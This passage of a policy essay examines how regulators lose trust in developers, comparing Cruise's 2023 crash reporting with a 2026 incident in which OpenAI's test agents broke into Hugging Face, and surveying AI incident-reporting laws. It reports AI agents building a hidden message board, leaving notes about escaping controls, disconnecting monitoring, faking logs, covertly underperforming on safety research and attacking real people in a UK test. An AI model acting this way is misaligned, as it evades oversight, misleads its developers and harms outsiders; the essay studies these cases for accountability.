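The national figure in Pew's series has been flat since 2023, but there have been large changes by age. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 to 52 and then to 47 per cent. The rise among adults under 30 is larger than the national jump of 2023, but other age groups offset it, so the national figure moved by one point. The rise was also slower than in 2023, when the share increased by 13 to 16 points in every age group within eight months. Among young adults it has since increased by about eight points in each of two years, which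 is closer to gradual erosion.

National averages can also hide opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 per cent. This combines a 20-point rise among Democrats, to 74 per cent, with a fall from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so many people were probably judging the president more than any decision about AI. In 2024 the parties hardly differed in their confidence in companies, but two years later 65 per cent of Democrats lacked it, compared with 53 per cent of Republicans.

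National polls can miss a loss of trust among a small group of people. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two such surveys is about 2.5 points. If 2 per cent of American adults, about five million people, lost all trust in AI on the day they learned that a company had lied to them, the national average would probably look the same in the following year's survey.

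## Case records: how regulators come to distrust a developer

A national poll can miss a sudden loss of trust, but regulators who stop trusting a company usually leave dated evidence in letters, subpoenas, suspended permits and lawsuits. Two cases involving AI have unusually full records. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI, four months after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In both cases, officials objected both to the failure and to what they thought the company had left out when describing it.

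### How a regulator's trust shows in its acts

If an official accepts a company's account of an accident and the account is wrong, the danger continues, and the public will blame the official as well as the company. Sending inspectors or demanding an outside audit reduces that risk, and suspending a permit removes most of it by stopping the activity. In a lawsuit, a judge decides whom to believe.

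*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) arranges such steps in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base with almost every company, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down when it does. Persuasion takes few resources, and punishing managers for an honest mistake may teach them to resist. But persuasion works only if managers believe that the regulator can and will use the heavier sanctions.

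Under this scheme, a company's place on the pyramid depends more on its cooperation than on the harm it caused. Two companies with identical accidents should end up on different steps if one reports everything and the other hides half of what happened.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue that escalating enforcement one step at a time is unsuitable when the next failure could be catastrophic. Officials may also struggle to tell real cooperation from a good imitation.

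A regulator's actions are also an imperfect measure of its trust. Some agencies inspect every company on a schedule, whether or not they trust it. Others distrust a company but have little legal power to act against it.

### The Cruise crash and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) largely owned, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 one of them collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation. Cruise agreed and kept its permits, so officials were still near the bottom of the pyramid.

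On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side-on collision. The car therefore pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

Cruise staff briefed several government agencies the next day. According to Cruise, they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Some regulators heard only that the car had hit the woman and stopped.

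On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, but Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive and other senior managers left (Michigan Public, 2024).

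Three authorities later penalised Cruise over its reports. In January 2024 it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million from California's utilities commission and had offered to settle for $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise and the commission settled on $112,500. That September the federal road safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing its cost and growing competition.

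### What the omission cost

Much of the record suggests that the missing information did more damage than the crash. Officials knew on 3 October that a robotaxi had run over a pedestrian, yet Cruise kept its permits for another three weeks. After the earlier collision with the fire engine, in which no concealment was alleged, Cruise had only had to halve its fleet temporarily. All three financial penalties were for what Cruise reported rather than how its car drove.

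The cause of the suspension itself is harder to identify, because the missing fact was about safety. A car that drags someone along a street is more dangerous than one that stops, so when officials learned about the dragging, they had reason to think worse of the car and the company at the same time. A serious enough crash can also lead to a suspension on its own. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, without accusing Uber of hiding anything.

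If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV would probably still have restricted its cars, perhaps just as severely, but there would have been no basis for the false-report case or the fines.

Whether anyone at Cruise meant to deceive officials took much longer to settle. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. In January 2024 the firm reported that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Cruise made its admission about its own false report ten months after the firm published its findings,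 so a regulator that waited for proof of intent before acting would have waited more than a year.

### OpenAI before the break-in

Officials differed in how much they trusted OpenAI before July 2026. In September 2025 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was "encouraged" after talking to the company about children's safety on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). By June 2026 Florida had gone as far as suing the company, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In the same month 42 states demanded records about the chatbot, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports.

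The break-in concerned something else. OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could find and exploit security flaws, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give the following sequence:

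| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal system, which grows into an unauthorised message board |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared system; staff take it offline, repair it and resume testing |
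| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

When Hugging Face made its announcement, it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

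Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account is that its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then informed Hugging Face. In either account, OpenAI was unaware of the attack for about a week.

OpenAI's ignorance of the attack reflects badly on its competence. But the company could not have concealed what it didn't know, and it went public a day after making the connection, which reflects rather well on its honesty in those first days. If the case had ended there, it would have looked like a serious competence violation followed by a prompt admission.

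### How the account grew

The known facts became worse for OpenAI over the following months. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 30 July the company had said its agents also reached four accounts on four other services. One outside researcher thought this was less alarming than it sounded, because some of those services had almost no protection.

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, fifteen attorneys general listed "red flags" from before the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama, one of the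 fifteen states, issued a subpoena later that month.

Two days after the letter, OpenAI researchers spoke at a security conference. According to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), the company had discovered the message board in early July and shut it down immediately. But according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, one team had seen message-board activity in May, the July repairs cleared the board only as a side effect, and the leaders handling the July response had not understood the board's significance. The reporter may have simplified the talk, but an official who compared the two accounts would have had reason to ask more questions.

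OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It called the incident a "warning shot" and listed remedies, including stricter isolation, closer monitoring and delays to some training. It also stressed that the attack had not affected its customers' data and that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release.

On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

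The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not about how OpenAI's managers behaved, which was outside its scope. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

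In September an outside researcher found that agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and begun testing the platform's systems as early as 13 May, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). OpenAI had not described this, though it had mentioned an agent using a Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. There is no sign that the agents broke into the platform in May, and OpenAI may have missed the significance of what they did. Still, a company loses more credibility when an outsider finds an omission than when it corrects the omission itself.

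### The October firings and the November suit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said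 that talking to METR was his job.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can punish a leak for good reasons or use a rule about leaks to silence critics. Suspicion was likely either way, because fifteen attorneys general had demanded protection for whistleblowers nine weeks earlier, and METR's independence had made OpenAI's August account more believable.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that it obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI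 had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

How bad that gap is depends on details a court will have to examine. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI did give the state the total. It would be a clear integrity violation if the company had led the public to think 27 was the full number.

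OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

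The suit seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that might be worth nearly $1 trillion. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he asks for binding orders to change how the company works. Those orders could matter more than the penalties.

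### One violation, many, or a new view of the past

The Cruise case is closest to a threshold event. The DMV had some earlier complaints about the cars, but it moved from reducing the fleet to suspending it entirely within weeks of learning about the dragging. Its view of both the car and the company's candour changed abruptly.

OpenAI's case differs from state to state. Florida already distrusted the company, so the break-in can have done little more than confirm that distrust. In California, a single event seems to have started the decline, and later discoveries continued it. Bonta went from encouragement to a lawsuit in under 14 months, but he didn't sue until about four months after the break-in, following an investigation and a subpoena.

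The break-in also changed how people interpreted earlier events. In May, an engineer could have seen a note left by one agent for another as a curiosity. After July, it looked like a warning that the company had failed to heed. The attorneys general took their red flags from press reports published after the attack, not from their own files, so they were learning about the earlier events and judging them at the same time.

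In the theory section's honesty example, one apparent concealment after a long clean record lowered the imaginary regulator's confidence from 98.5 to 77 per cent. If the regulator also stops giving the company any credit for that record, confidence falls to 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the total fall comes from reinterpreting the past.

Officials' wording suggests they were unsure at first whether OpenAI's failure was one of competence or integrity. In August the fifteen attorneys general wrote of the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. By November Bonta was alleging that it had knowingly taken risks and misled people about them. The managers in the experiment by Elangovan and colleagues also distinguished between failures of competence and failures of integrity.

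### Why two cases prove little

Both cases are well documented because they ended badly. A company that reports a failure fully and fixes it rarely ends up in court. Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, recalled its robotaxi software in 2024 after one car hit a utility pole, and went on operating. That fits the idea that regulators tolerate errors a company admits, but hitting a pole is far less serious than dragging a person. Testing the idea would require comparing many failures of similar severity, some reported fully and some not.

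The documents also come from parties with a stake in how the events are judged. Bonta's complaint is one side of an unfinished case, and lawyers write complaints to win. OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident while several states were considering legal action.

Political motives also play a part. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an AI company is unlikely to lose them votes when most Americans have little confidence in the industry. Party loyalty alone can't explain the reaction, since the fifteen who wrote in August were all Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, but officials in both parties can seek popularity. OpenAI has complained about being singled out, but Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was also looking into other developers.

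Finally, the different sanctions are weak evidence of which company officials trusted less, because the officials had different powers. The DMV could stop Cruise's cars with one order. California issues no permit for developing AI models, so Bonta had no permit to suspend and went to court instead.

### Graded responses and firm triggers

A graded response makes sense when a company reports its errors promptly and completely. The request to halve Cruise's fleet is a good model because it reduced the danger while officials investigated and still allowed harsher steps later. AI regulators lack an equivalent. The fifteen attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to pause its riskiest tests. If regulators could order a pause on one kind of test until outsiders had checked the safeguards, that would fill much of the gap between sending a letter and suing. For tests that could harm many people, Baldwin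 and Black's objection applies, and the regulator should require outsiders to check the safeguards before the first test.

Regulators need a firmer rule for concealment, and companies should know it in advance. If a company leaves out an important fact that it knew when it reported an incident, the regulator should stop relying on its reports and send inspectors, whatever the reason for the omission. The rule shouldn't depend on intent, which took over a year to establish in the Cruise case. The regulator can wait for evidence of intent before punishing the company. The rule should also allow honest corrections, because first reports are often incomplete. OpenAI needed five weeks after its announcement to publish a full account, but Cruise had the video of the dragging the day after it happened.

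The penalty for hiding a failure also has to be much larger than the penalty for reporting one. Suppose a company expects officials to discover one in four hidden incidents. If reporting an incident costs it $1 million, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $4 million. By that standard, Cruise's fines, about $2.1 million in total, were a weak deterrent compared with the loss of its permits.

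Regulators can weaken this incentive by accident. According to Boone, Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Officials can't be expected to ignore published evidence, but if they treat a disclosed weakness as harshly as a hidden one, a company's lawyers will advise it to disclose less. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents reduce the problem by leaving companies less choice.

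### Who the auditors answer to

Outside auditors let a regulator rely less on a company's word. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must also set up internal safety teams. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are set.

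The companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the terms of each contract matter. Quinn Emanuel and METR both produced useful reports, but Cruise was already a Quinn Emanuel client, and OpenAI decided which dates METR could cover. An auditor's report would be more convincing if a regulator chose or approved the auditor, if the auditor could examine managers' decisions as well as the software, and if the company could redact only trade secrets and security details. The company can still pay the auditor, as long as it can't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

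The audits should also cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's four new evaluators will monitor testing before release, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Depending on how OpenAI defines their task, the evaluators might not have seen that model.

After an incident, investigators need more than a routine audit provides. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests using a narrower inquiry to publish basic facts earlier.

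Auditors can give officials better information, but they can't make a company act on it. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a place for self-regulation as long as the state could impose stricter regulation when it failed. They also wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in negotiations, so that officials could not grow too close to a company unnoticed. The citizens' board in Slovic's study, which could close the plant, was a stronger version of this idea. The White House accord would come closer to that version if the auditors reported to someone who could stop a test.

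## Disclosing incidents: evidence and reporting rules

Auditors depend on what a company shows them, and the company is often the first to know that its system has failed. It may lose some trust at once by announcing a failure that nobody outside has noticed, but if it keeps quiet and someone finds out, people may see an ordinary fault as an integrity violation. In experiments, companies mostly did as well or better when they broke bad news themselves than when someone else did, but the experiments leave out cases where nobody finds out. The law does little to resolve this dilemma, because American states require reports only of extreme events and the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later.

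### Breaking the news first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. According to *How to tell the crisis*, crisis advisers recommend quick and full disclosure, but organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* has a typical design. Its 273 Dutch participants read a scenario about an organisation in a crisis. The researchers varied whether the organisation broke the news itself, whether its earlier reputation was good or bad, and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or immoral conduct. They then measured trust and willingness to buy. The eight resulting groups had about 34 people each, enough to detect only fairly large differences between any two groups.

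In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, people trusted a brand more, on average, when it disclosed a negative incident itself than when a third party did. Disclosing first helped the brand keep trust after a moral failure, but not when the incident was a harmful product. Earlier experiments had found a benefit with harmful products too, so it is unclear how much a developer gains by being first to announce an honest mistake.

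The benefit of disclosing moral failures is compatible with the apology experiments, in which people accused of dishonesty did better by denying it while the facts were in doubt. In those experiments a confession removed the doubt, whereas in the stealing-thunder experiments everyone learned about the misconduct and only who revealed it differed. The evidence therefore favours disclosure if the news will come out anyway, but it offers little guidance to a company that expects to keep the misconduct secret.

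*Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for less well-regarded companies but made no difference for companies with a good reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found a stronger benefit among people attached to the brand. Both findings can be true, since customers can be attached to a brand that the public thinks poorly of.

Disclosing a crisis first seems to work by improving people's opinion of the company, and in *Softening the blow* perceived trustworthiness accounted for the effect. Disclosing first did not make Lee's participants think the crisis was less severe. Lee also found that the strategy was more effective when people weren't aware that the company was trying to persuade them, so an AI company that admits a failure in the middle of a launch announcement may get little credit for candour.

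These experiments concern brands and organisations in general, so applying their results to AI developers is an inference. The results may not hold for brands everywhere, either. Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* and concluded that the strategy may work differently across cultures, but six pairs are too few to show where it fails.

A food company can withdraw a contaminated product, but an AI developer may not know why its model misbehaved, so an honest disclosure has to admit that the failure could happen again. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, calling it "pretty nuts" that OpenAI could not say how to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

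### When hiding a failure looks cheaper

A company might stay silent about a fault if it thinks discovery is unlikely. As a rough illustration, suppose that disclosing the fault lowers trust in the company by 5 points on a 100-point scale, that discovered concealment lowers it by 40, and that undiscovered concealment has no effect. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the average loss from concealment is 40*p* points, which is less than the 5 points lost through disclosure only if *p* is below 12.5 per cent.

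The numbers are invented, and the answer changes if one loss lasts longer than the other. If customers forgive a disclosed fault after one year but a cover-up only after five, the losses become 5 × 1 and 40 × 5, and the break-even chance falls to 2.5 per cent.

The chance of discovery also grows with the number of people who know. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is 11.4 per cent with six people and 13.2 per cent with seven. Over three years, three people are enough to pass 12.5 per cent, and a serious AI incident usually involves more engineers than that.

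Like the earlier calculation about false denials, this one includes only the company's losses. If a hospital's AI system has underestimated how urgently 40 patients need treatment, the hospital owes them the facts even if nobody else would ever find out. The break-even figure is useful to lawmakers, who need to know when companies will be tempted to hide something, but it doesn't determine what a company should do.

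### Employees and outside investigators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some employees who might reveal a hidden failure. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act forbids these companies to retaliate against staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

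The new protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that older California law protects anyone who reports a violation of the act, including other employees. But a product engineer who learns of something dangerous but legal has less protection than a safety researcher.

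These reports matter because the state has few other ways to check whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Outside investigators make it more likely that incidents are discovered, but only as far as their access allows. OpenAI restricted which dates and questions METR could cover in August. Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Reporters also uncover incidents.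 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes how Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws show how differently governments handle AI incident reports:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York |
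| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
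| Recipient | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for the high-risk rules | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Made public | Reports go to authorities, not the public | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |

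The European entries come from several summaries. AI CERTs, a training company, gives the deadlines, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* names the national authorities as the recipients of incident reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises systems that are built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model or are part of very large online platforms.

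According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the act's general start date unchanged, apart from provisions with their own dates. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and education, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect yet. Article 55, however, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

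California and New York define a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
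- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million for any violation. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, but its new office can consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Under both laws, a developer "may" amend a report when it learns more. Corrections should be mandatory, given how much OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack changed over five weeks.

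That attack was the first prominent test of SB 53, and California officials decided that the act did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. METR found later in August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. On that evidence, it seems at least arguable that the fourth category applies, although someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

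A lower reporting threshold might have helped more than a stricter deadline, by requiring OpenAI to report the message board and unauthorised internet access that one of its teams noticed in May. A stricter deadline would not have brought the company's July announcement forward, because it went public a day after linking its agents to the attack.

The rules may soon change. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

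### Faults too small to report

A threshold based on severe harm can miss many small harms. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medication advice in 1 of every 10,000 health conversations, and a series of updates raises this to 4. With a million such conversations a month, dangerous answers rise from 100 to 400 a month. If 60 people become seriously ill over a year, SB 53 requires no report, because its 50-person threshold applies to a single incident and a wrong answer is not a loss of control. The EU's definition could cover each illness separately, but only if the chatbot counts as a high-risk system and someone traces the illness to it.

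The users in this example are in the accountant's position. Each may notice a few more mistakes than before, but nobody outside the company can see the total. An incident law can't give a regulator early warning of this kind of erosion, however short its reporting deadline.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a gradual change, but they are confidential and cover rare disasters rather than the quality of everyday answers.

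### Near misses and error rates

Aviation has a system for learning from failures that hurt nobody. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

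The people who collect the reports therefore don't impose penalties. AI developers have no comparable guarantee. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue. An independent body that gave limited protection to companies that reported near misses promptly would probably hear about more of them. The protection shouldn't cover harm to outsiders or deliberate concealment.

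Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. If a report said that "a large developer's agents escaped a test in May", readers could often guess which developer it was. The public would also have to trust the body that read the full reports.

Near-miss reports can show how things go wrong, but not how often. People choose what to report, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. A developer could measure how often its model makes errors by having outsiders test each version on a fresh sample of the same kinds of question and publish the share it got wrong.

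A test needs enough questions to detect a small rise in the error rate. If the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent, a test of 10,000 questions would find about 10 errors before and 15 after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 questions the figures would be about 100 and 150, which is convincing evidence that the error rate has risen. Testers would also need to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

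### OpenAI's report on covert underperformance

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a fault in its GPT-6 Astra model that outsiders would find hard to detect. Staff had noticed that the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when researchers described the work as improving AI capabilities, and about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

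OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. It said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI admitted that it had not found the exact cause.

No reporting law clearly required this disclosure. Customers were unlikely to discover the fault through ordinary use because they had no matched tasks to compare. In the calculation above, a low chance of discovery makes concealment look low-risk, so OpenAI's decision to publish is some evidence of integrity.

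The timing weakens that evidence. Astra had been on sale since 3 September, and by November OpenAI was under investigation in California and in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had fired. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to look candid, and more people than usual might reveal problems. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had earlier said the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The November finding does not contradict this, because quietly doing poor work is different from violating those restrictions, but readers who remembered the reassurance might feel misled.

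### Anthropic and the British test

The second case began when an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks.

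Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake online identities. The project's developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour that it might have missed. Searches like this can find near misses that nobody has reported.

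The institute, not Anthropic, first announced the incident on 4 August. In its first response, Anthropic told Axios that the case "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, which drew attention to the test more than to the model. By October Anthropic had shifted its emphasis to the model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

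The institute also published its own investigation in October. When it replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. This makes it harder to excuse the behaviour as a misunderstanding about whether the test was real. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be limited to tests.

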